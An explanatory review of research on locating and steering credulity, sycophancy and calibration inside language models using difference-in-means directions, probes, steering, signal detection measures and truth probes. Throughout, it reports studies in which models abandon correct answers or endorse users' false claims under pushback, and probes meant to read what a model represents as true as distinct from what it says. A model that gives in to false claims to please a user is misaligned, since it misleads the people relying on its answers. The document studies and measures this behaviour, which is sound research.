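# Locating and steering credulity, skepticism and calibration in language models

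## Epistemic dispositions, and how a trait is looked for inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Much of the text it works from consists of claims made by others, such as a user's opinion, a figure in a document or a search result. Models can respond differently to the same claim. When a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, some models correct the user and others agree. Some drop a correct answer as soon as a web page contradicts it, while others repeat their first answer whatever the page contains. These models differ in epistemic disposition, a standing tendency to form, keep or revise beliefs in a certain way.

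Researchers can study tendencies such as credulity from outside, by asking a model many questions, and they have begun to look for them inside the model too. A running model computes long lists of numbers, and particular directions in the space of those numbers often correspond to properties of the text or of the coming answer. If credulity had such a direction, developers could monitor it or turn it down without retraining the model. Researchers don't yet know whether it has one, or whether turning it down would make answers more truthful or merely more contrary.

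The work requires access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models seldom give to outsiders. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training and fixed afterward). Most of these models have about 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

### Tendencies and what underlies them

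A glass can be fragile without breaking. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) uses this example to define its terms. Fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, a blow is the circumstance that triggers the shattering, and the properties of the glass that make it shatter are the causal basis.

A fragile thing can survive being struck, as a glass in packing material would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects such counterexamples to the simple definition of a fragile thing as one that would break if struck. Similarly, a developer's instruction never to change an answer can keep a credulous language model from appearing credulous, and an instruction to play a flatterer can make a model appear credulous when it isn't. According to the philosophers Manley and Wasserman, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break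 in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it. This account suits language models because a researcher can run one model on thousands of prompts and because proportions come in degrees. But somebody has to choose the situations, and a different set of test questions may lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

### What counts as credulous

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that people are born with a "principle of credulity", which he described in *The Philosophy of Reid* as "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others". He thought this disposition was unlimited in children until they encountered deceit. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust testimony only because we have found it to be usually true, and that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's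 *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, their successors still disagree. Reid's hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Hume's require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and object that without this requirement a person could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger.

For Reid, credulity is a useful endowment, but in work on language models the word is a criticism and means accepting claims more readily than the evidence warrants. "Accepting" refers to behavior here, so a model accepts a claim when its answer affirms or relies on it. If a model accepts sixty of a hundred claims that each have a 20% chance of being true, given the prompt and what the model has learned, it is credulous about that batch. A single acceptance would not show this, since a careful judge also gets some claims wrong.

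Skepticism is demanding more evidence before accepting a claim. It can be well placed, as when a model starts to reject forged citations, or indiscriminate, as when it starts to reject everything. Distinguishing the two requires measuring both discrimination (how well the model separates true claims from false ones) and threshold (how much support it needs before accepting a claim).

Both definitions depend on a standard of what the evidence warrants, and Reid's and Hume's successors disagree about that standard. Experimenters mostly avoid the dispute. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, analyze only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. If the model then endorses a user's wrong answer, it has deferred too much on either philosophical view, because its own knowledge counted against the claim. Such tests leave out claims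 on which the model has no view of its own, which are the cases where the two schools disagree.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration, too, is a pattern across many cases, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence is not evidence of bad calibration, since one in five such answers should be wrong. A model could be well calibrated about its own answers and still too credulous about other people's claims, or the reverse.

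A single word can also cover more than one disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most metaphysicians think some dispositions are "multi-track", meaning that different triggers can bring them out. Fragility, for example, may show when an object is struck, twisted or shaken. Credulity in a language model might likewise be one tendency that users, documents and tools all trigger, or the model might have one tendency to believe users and an unrelated one to believe documents.

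### Cue, state and tendency

The causal basis of a model's credulity must lie in its weights. Together with the prompt, the weights fix the probability of every next token, which is what the philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson require of a causal basis when a disposition shows itself only with some probability. But the weights as a whole are the basis of everything the model does, so researchers look for a smaller basis for credulity.

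What they mostly examine is activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. It belongs to one episode, and the next prompt produces a different one. A disposition, by contrast, is a fact about what the weights would do with a great many prompts. So when researchers find a pattern of activations that goes along with deferring to a source, the pattern may encode any of the following:

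- a cue, meaning something in the text, such as the title "Professor" or a confident tone;
- a momentary state, such as being about to agree in this particular answer;
- a standing tendency, meaning how readily the model goes from cues of that sort to agreement across prompts in general.

A thermostat also has a cue (the sensor reading), a state (the heater being on) and a tendency (the dial setting). Warming the sensor with a hand will switch the heating off without changing the dial setting. Similarly, if a researcher stops a model from detecting the word "Professor", the model will defer less, even though its weights still link professors to deference as strongly as before.

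A model's own traits are easy to confuse with its representations of traits, because a model needs to represent traits to read about them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derives directions for the Big Five personality traits from questionnaire items, and the same directions also sort adjectives by the trait they describe. A direction that separates "gullible" from "wary" might likewise represent the meanings of those words, which a model needs to summarize a novel whether or not it is gullible itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction for emotions: the best evidence concerns concepts of emotions, and directions for the present speaker's emotion overlap with those derived from stories about third persons.

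Some authors use the word "disposition" more freely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) applies the phrase "internal model dispositions" to biases, sentiments and abstract tendencies that researchers can easily manipulate by adding vectors. But being easy to manipulate does not make something a disposition. Covering a device's sensor also easily changes its behavior, without changing how it responds to what it senses.

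### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector **h**, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it in two steps:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

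Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN is a normalization that rescales the numbers before they enter either part. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, each layer's output stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. This makes the stream convenient both to read from and to intervene on.

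Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to take activations from, and the choice affects what they find. An activation from just before the answer begins can reflect the prompt and the answer to come. An activation from the end of the answer also reflects the answer's words, so a pattern there may show only that the model wrote "you're right" a few tokens earlier.

### From two groups of cases to a direction

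A direction is a vector in activation space along which, researchers think, some property varies. The simplest way to get one is the difference in means. Collect activations from cases with the property (the set D⁺) and from cases without it (D⁻), average each set, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

In a toy example, a model's activations consist of only two numbers. A source contradicts the model's first answer in five cases. The model defers to the source in three and keeps its answer in two.

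| Case | Model defers? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (6, 1) | 17 |
| B | yes | (4, 0) | 12 |
| C | yes | (2, 2) | 4 |
| D | no | (2, 1) | 5 |
| E | no | (0, 3) | −3 |

The deferring cases average (4, 1) and the non-deferring cases average (1, 2), so the direction w, which is the difference between them, is (3, −1). The score of an activation h is its dot product with the direction, h·w, which is three times its first number, minus its second. The deferring average scores 11 and the non-deferring average scores 1.

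A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, h·w + b, but it learns the weights w and the offset b from labeled examples. Fitting lets the probe use whatever helps predict the labels, including a number in h that differs only slightly but consistently between the groups. The difference in means is computed without fitting, so it includes every average difference between the groups, whether or not it helps predict the labels.

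Flaws in the cases carry over into the results of both methods. If cases A to C had all mentioned a professor and D and E had not, (3, −1) might just be the direction for professors. The same caution applies to the vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), which come from an existing library of roles. The library's Skeptic vector is the model's average activation while playing a skeptic minus its average activation as the default assistant. This vector points toward playing a skeptic, which may include a skeptic's turns of phrase as well as the demand for evidence.

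Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A cosine near 0 shows that the directions are different but, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, not that the model uses them independently when it produces an answer.

### How well a score separates the groups

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

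Pairing each of the three deferring cases in the table with each of the two non-deferring ones gives six pairs. A and B each outscore both D and E, which makes four correct pairs. C outscores E but falls just below D. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC of 0.83 doesn't depend on where a researcher sets the cutoff for predicting deference. Predicting deference for scores above 6, halfway between the two averages, misses case C. Lowering the cutoff to 3 catches C but wrongly includes D. AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases, so a high value doesn't show how much pressure it takes before the model starts to defer.

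Cases C and D also illustrate overlap between the groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that when the groups overlap along the line between their averages, an activation's position on that line less consistently indicates how the model interprets a case. Pushing an activation along the line is then less likely to change what the model does.

Even an AUROC of 1 shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

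### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering is changing activations along a direction while the model runs, in order to change its behavior. The commonest form adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A new activation, (4, 2), scores 10 and so looks like a deferring case. Adding the direction once (α = 1) gives (7, 1), which scores 20, higher than any case in the table. If the model uses this direction to choose between a source's answer and its own, this addition should make it defer more readily, and a negative α should make it defer less readily.

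The effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector and the size of the model's activations. The vector (3, −1) has a length of about 3.16, and adding it once raises the score by 10, the whole gap between the two averages. Many researchers first shrink the vector to length 1, so the same α moves the activation less than a third as far. Kelkar and colleagues steer toward their Skeptic role with a coefficient of 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B and 200 in Qwen 3 32B, where activations are smaller.

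Projection removal deletes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For (4, 2), both h·w and w·w equal 10, so the formula subtracts exactly one copy of (3, −1) and leaves (1, 3). The new score is 3 × 1 − 3 = 0. Steering with α = −1 would give the same result here, but only because h·w equals w·w. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts however much of the direction the activation contains. From (7, 1), steering with α = −1 leads back to (4, 2), while removal subtracts two copies and gives (1, 3). The average non-deferring activation, (1, 2), contains only a tenth of a copy, so removal shifts it only to (0.7, 2.1).

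Removing the direction always sets the score to zero, even if zero is not a typical score for the model. In the example, zero is close to the non-deferring average of 1, so the altered activation still resembles one the model would produce by itself. In a real model, both groups' scores may be far from zero. Removal then creates an activation that the model would rarely or never produce by itself, and a changed answer may be a sign of damage. Removal also deletes any other information the direction carries, such as the fact that the source is a professor.

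Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output, so the model in effect runs on slightly different weights while the vector is in place. This can change the model's tendency to defer across all prompts, even if the vector encodes only a cue or a momentary state. Researchers can therefore give a model a new tendency without having found the source of the old one.

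## What would show that a disposition has been located

Suppose a research team computes a credulity direction from a few hundred conversations, subtracts it while the model runs, and finds that the model now accepts fewer false claims. The team would like to say that it has located the model's credulity and steered it for the better. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Credulity is one trait in this model, so a single direction could stand for it.
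2. The direction predicts credulous answers in cases that the team did not use to compute it.
3. Changing activations along the direction changes how credulous the answers are, and an arbitrary change of the same size does not.
4. Related behaviors stay as they were.
5. The model becomes better at telling true claims from false ones, and doesn't merely accept fewer claims of both kinds.

Each premise needs evidence of its own, because one can hold while the next fails.

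### Whether the behavior is one trait

If giving in to users is one trait, models that yield easily to one kind of pressure should yield easily to others. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this by replaying scripted exchanges about 760,000 times on eleven frontier models, with and without a line of pushback. Some lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the model's answer. The models' ranking by how easily they yielded to one kind was almost unrelated to their ranking on the other. A direction computed from one kind of pushback may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles the other.

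A stricter test, called double dissociation, comes from cognitive science. In the standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats, damage to one brain region, Broca's area, impairs speech production but spares comprehension, and damage to another, Wernicke's area, does the reverse. The two abilities must therefore be at least partly independent. One lesion would not show this, because any brain damage might impair speech production before comprehension.

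In a language model, steering vectors take the place of lesions. If vector A makes a model agree less with false factual claims without changing its agreement with opinions, and vector B does the reverse, then a single inner level of agreeableness cannot drive both behaviors. That level would have to be lower under A than under B to explain the factual agreement, but higher to explain the agreement with opinions. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this for any single process that pushes both measures the same way.

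The proof rules out a single process but does not establish that there are two separate parts. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation between verbal and spatial memory using a model with no dedicated module for either. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a literature showing the same for distributed networks, and a language model is a distributed network.

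In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) applied the standard to two behaviors. In factual sycophancy, the model withdraws an accurate correction after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it gives up a neutral stance and endorses the user's opinion. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two behaviors had a cosine of 0.84, and each vector changed the other behavior about as much as its own. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, against 19 for the factual vector. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, against 11 for the opinion vector. Each vector still affected the other behavior, so the separation was only partial even in Llama. Because the results differed between the two models,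 researchers have to establish separation in each model they study.

### Whether the direction predicts unseen cases

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B for a direction that predicts when the model will drop a right answer. Each model answered trivia questions, received a scripted objection, and answered again. The objection expressed bare doubt, claimed expertise, appealed to emotion, or reported that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to the right one only about 13% of the time.

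These rates depend on how replies are graded. A reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but abandons it. Searching replies for the correct answer would have lowered the measured rate by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, so Aamir and Bin Adil used another language model to identify the final answer in each reply.

The two models switched answers about equally often, but Qwen switched more after bare doubt and Llama more after an emotional appeal. Qwen switched in 49.7% of episodes after doubt and 37.7% after the emotional appeal, while Llama switched in 37.8% and 52.4%, respectively. Some questions produced a switch after only one of these two objections. In Qwen, that objection was doubt on 32 questions and the emotional appeal on 13. In Llama, it was doubt on 8 and the emotional appeal on 32. Both differences were statistically significant.

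For the internal search, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer, at every layer. For each question, they computed the difference in means between episodes where the model gave in and episodes where it held firm, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing within questions matters because some answers are uncertain from the start, and a direction computed across questions might detect only that uncertainty. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that the answers models later abandoned were already longer and more hedged before any challenge.

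The validation had four parts:

- **Held-out questions.** The researchers left out one question, computed the direction from the rest, and scored the episodes of the missing question. They repeated this for every question. Leaving out single episodes would have been too lenient, since episodes of one question share most of their text.
- **Shuffled labels.** They shuffled the labels "gave in" and "held firm" within each question twenty times and reran the whole procedure. This shows what scores the method produces when there is nothing to find.
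- **A positive control.** They ran the same procedure on a distinction that the activations must contain, namely whether the prompt includes an objection at all.
- **A preset bar.** Before the test they required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeded the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the data used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
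| On held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction barely beat the shuffled labels, Llama's did not beat them, and both fell far short of 0.70. In an earlier pilot with 52 Qwen episodes, the direction scored 0.53 on held-out questions, which is close to guessing. It had scored 0.81 on its own data, with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer.

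### Why few examples and many dimensions produce false directions

The pilot had 26 episodes of each kind, and each of Qwen's activations contains 1,536 numbers. Suppose those numbers were pure noise, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose somebody assigned the labels by coin toss. The difference in means w would still appear to work. Each activation h is part of its own group's average, so its score h·w includes a share of its dot product with itself:

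$$\frac{h \cdot h}{26} \approx \frac{1536}{26} \approx 59$$

This term adds about 59 to the score of every case labeled "gave in" and subtracts about 59 from every case labeled "held firm". The rest of the score is chance variation with a standard deviation of about 11, so the two groups separate almost perfectly even though the labels are meaningless. Neither average includes new cases, so their scores contain only chance variation and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

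Real activations are less extreme because many of their numbers rise and fall together, so they effectively have far fewer independent dimensions. That is probably why the pilot scored 0.81 and not nearly 1. The pattern is still the same, but it weakens with more data because the self-term is divided by a larger number. When Aamir and Bin Adil went from 52 episodes to 355, the score at their chosen layer, measured on the data used to compute the direction, fell from 0.79 to 0.62.

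### What the null result leaves open

Aamir and Bin Adil searched for a single linear direction, at one token position, in two small models, with 48 usable questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama. They point out that capitulation could still have a nonlinear representation, one spread over several directions, or one in the attention heads, where other researchers have found a signal. They also did not change any activations, so their null result does not show whether steering would work.

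The perfect control score shows that the procedure works, but not that it would detect a weak signal, because prompts with an objection are easy to recognize by their greater length and different format. The shuffled labels are more informative about weak signals, since an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the thresholds they gave.

Model size mattered. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the same two researchers tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights on 568 questions, with five wordings of each type of objection. No model with fewer than 7 billion weights reached 0.70. Qwen's 7-billion-weight model scored 0.778, its 14-billion-weight model 0.720, and Llama's 8-billion-weight model 0.710.

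The new wordings also removed the difference between doubt and emotion as forms of pressure in Llama-1B, so the earlier result had depended on particular sentences. However, the reversal between model families persisted in larger models. Doubt had the larger effect in Qwen-7B, by 49 questions to 15, and emotion had the larger effect in Llama-8B, by 45 to 19.

One remaining confound is that the direction might partly separate types of objection. Each question was paired with each type only once, so whenever a model gave in once and held firm once on the same question, the two objections were of different types. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction within each type, and all 46 pairs of these directions had positive cosines. It is therefore unlikely that the direction only detects objection types, although they devised this check after seeing the data.

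Probes in general can pick up on wording instead of the disposition they are meant to detect, and testing them on held-out questions does not remove this problem. Baez and colleagues read activations at the end of the model's reply, and their probes for factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma scored 0.98 and 0.93. A simple classifier given only the words of the replies scored 0.97 and 0.91. The Gemma probes may therefore have detected little more than phrases of agreement that the model had already written.

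### Whether changing the direction changes the behavior

A model can hold information, such as whether a statement is true, without using it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants, whether statements with and without a negation were true. Probes read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model's activations, yet several models' answers did not reflect that information. Clear separation between two groups of activations does not predict successful steering. Across the 50 behaviors in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, it explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

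To find out whether models use the capitulation direction, Aamir and Bin Adil removed it from every layer and tested the models on held-out questions. In Qwen-7B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −8.3 to −1.2 points, so about three quarters of the capitulation remained. Removal had no detectable effect in Llama-8B, whose direction had barely passed the threshold, or in Qwen-1.5B, whose direction had failed it. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that how well a direction predicts capitulation helps indicate whether removing it will have an effect. The results fit this suggestion, but three models provide limited evidence.

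A removal that leaves the model's behavior unchanged is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because the same information may lie along other directions that later layers can read.

A successful intervention needs controls, because pushing activations hard enough in any direction will disturb the answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared difference-in-means vectors with three kinds of substitute:

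- **Random vectors of the same length** show what a push of that size does by itself.
- **Shuffled-label vectors** come from the same pairs of examples, but with the positive and negative example swapped at random in each pair. They keep the topics and style of the examples and lose the contrast between them.
- **Random vectors of matched disturbance** have a strength set so that they alter the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

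Raj ran this comparison in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, on seven behaviors including sycophancy and refusal. Averaged over 109 steering settings, the real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on held-out questions, while the effects of all three substitutes were near zero. So the vectors carried something specific to the behavior, though they may not be the model's only representation of it.

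Such a comparison needs more than one random vector. In a story-writing experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The probe-guided direction shifted it much more, but a weaker effect could have been indistinguishable from random shifts of that size. Raj drew twenty vectors per setting for both the same-length and the shuffled-label control.

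### Whether related behaviors stay put

A claim that steering has no side effects covers only the behaviors tested, so the evidence for this premise comes from testing behaviors that the intervention should not affect, including some not used to choose its strength. Raj chose strengths that kept estimated losses on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense within three percentage points. The same settings lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 10 points on average, although the drop was individually clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

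Tests of whether a credulity direction affects other behaviors should begin with the most closely related ones, such as politeness, refusal and following instructions. Double dissociation is useful here. If subtracting a credulity vector leaves refusals unchanged, refusals may just be hard to change. Showing that a refusal vector changes refusals but not credulity rules out that explanation.

Steering researchers often call an intervention selective when it changes the target behavior and leaves others mostly intact, but in work on probes the word means something else. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced tasks with random labels that a probe can only memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe can be highly selective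 in this sense even if steering along its direction disrupts several other behaviors.

### Better discrimination or a moved threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives separate measures of discrimination (d′) and threshold (c). It needs two rates: H, the share of true claims that the model accepts, and F, the share of false claims that it accepts. The two measures are then

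$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

The formulas assume that each claim has some amount of support in the model. This support follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −d′/2 for false claims and +d′/2 for true claims. The model accepts a claim when its support exceeds c. If H is the share of true claims the model accepts and F is the share of false claims it accepts, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c. A positive c means that the model leans toward rejection.

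Here are two ways steering might change a model that accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Accuracy is calculated for equal numbers of true and false claims.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Higher threshold only | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 | 67% |
| Better discrimination | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 84% |

Both changes cut the acceptance of false claims from 50% to 16%, so a test with only false claims could not distinguish them. A fair test also needs true claims, preferably from both sides of a topic.

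Researchers studying people ran into the same problem. In the online game Bad News, players spread misinformation to learn its techniques, and early studies found that they rated false headlines as less reliable afterward. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reviews reanalyses of these studies that used signal detection methods. Most found that players had become more doubtful of all headlines and no better at telling true ones from false ones. One exception came from a study in India that used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, reversed the order of the two sets for half of them, and found no change in how well they told true headlines from false ones or in how doubtful they were overall.

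The formulas for d′ and c assume that support for true and false claims varies equally widely. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested a related assumption about the probabilities that three language models gave to their own right and wrong answers. It failed in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, moving only the threshold changes the computed d′. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold.

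The closest test of this premise so far concerns action rather than belief. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether a situation calls for using a tool. They steered five models toward acting and measured the effect on a tool-use benchmark. Mistral-Small-24B went from calling the tool in 37% of cases to 55%, and its criterion (c) fell from +0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy dropped by about three points. Accuracy changed by no more than four points in any of the five models. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value, so d′ stayed steady partly because of that choice.

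Dong and colleagues provided stronger evidence by training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves and testing them on outside benchmarks. The threshold moved toward acting every time, while AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five benchmarks where it was available. Accuracy tended to rise where a model had been too cautious and to fall where it had been too ready to act.

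Part of a model's threshold may be unrelated to evidence. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant acting, the caution of four of the sixteen models proved to be mostly a bias toward the word "no". On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, raising or lowering the probability of that word worked as well as steering the activations. Training on correct answers improved discrimination and raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, but on the outside benchmarks it did no better than training on shuffled labels.

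## Whether models represent truth in one way or many

To accept fewer false claims without also rejecting true ones, a model needs something in its activations that distinguishes the two. Developers could try to make its answers depend more on a single truth signal if that signal covered every subject and situation. But if the model has separate signals for geography, arithmetic and giving in to a user, fixing one might not help the others and could make them worse.

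Training on ordinary text could produce a truth signal even though nobody labels the text as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth or falsity of earlier statements helped predict later ones. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, but their one-layer model shows only one way a truth signal could arise.

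### Four things that usually coincide

To find a truth direction, researchers label statements as true or false and fit a probe to the labels. The probe can succeed by reading anything that matches the labels, and at least four things often do:

- **Truth** is whether the claim matches the world.
- **The model's belief** is, for present purposes, the answer it gives when the question is neutral.
- **The coming answer** is what the model is about to say.
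- **The user's expectation** is what the user seems to want to hear.

The definition of belief is provisional. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also warn that a model's report about itself may simply be the reply its training favors.

| Situation | Truth | Belief | Coming answer | User's expectation |
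|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, model is right | A | A | A | none |
| Neutral question, model has learned a misconception | A | B | B | none |
| Expert user proposes D, model gives in | A | A | D | D |

A probe trained only on cases like the first could be detecting what is true, what the model believes, or what the model is about to answer. Distinguishing between these requires the other two cases.

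### Early probes and the trouble with "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what models know as distinct from what they say, without using any truth labels. Their method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and builds two versions, x⁺ answered "Yes" and x⁻ answered "No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer separate them. It then fits a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p of being true, by minimizing

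$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything, because it is 0.25 in that case and only 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered examples into the prompt. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models' outputs, so the evidence for a gap between what models represent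 as true and what they output came mainly from UnifiedQA.

Any feature that flips between the two versions of a question satisfies the formula as well as truth does. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) repeats the concern that unsupervised probes may track whatever feature of the text is most salient.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the idea with negation. They trained neural-network probes on activations from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, using Azaria and Mitchell's design. Probes trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably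 learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed that that feature might be how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association will label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. Training probes on statements together with their negations counteracts this, and in the Llama-2 models they studied, it improved how well probes transferred to other topics. In the versions with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

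They also distinguished a statement's truth from its probability under the model. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. On datasets of this kind, probes trained to recognize probable text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

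To test for a causal effect, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in Llama-2-13B. A logistic regression direction from the same data classified statements about as well but scored only 0.33. Because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, we can't tell whether either direction represents truth or common belief.

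In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the negation failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six, those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. A stronger result comes from their test of whether the probes themselves created the apparent structure. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on animal facts, compared with 1.0 with the real weights.

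How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, meaning they separated true from false almost perfectly but reversed the labels. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

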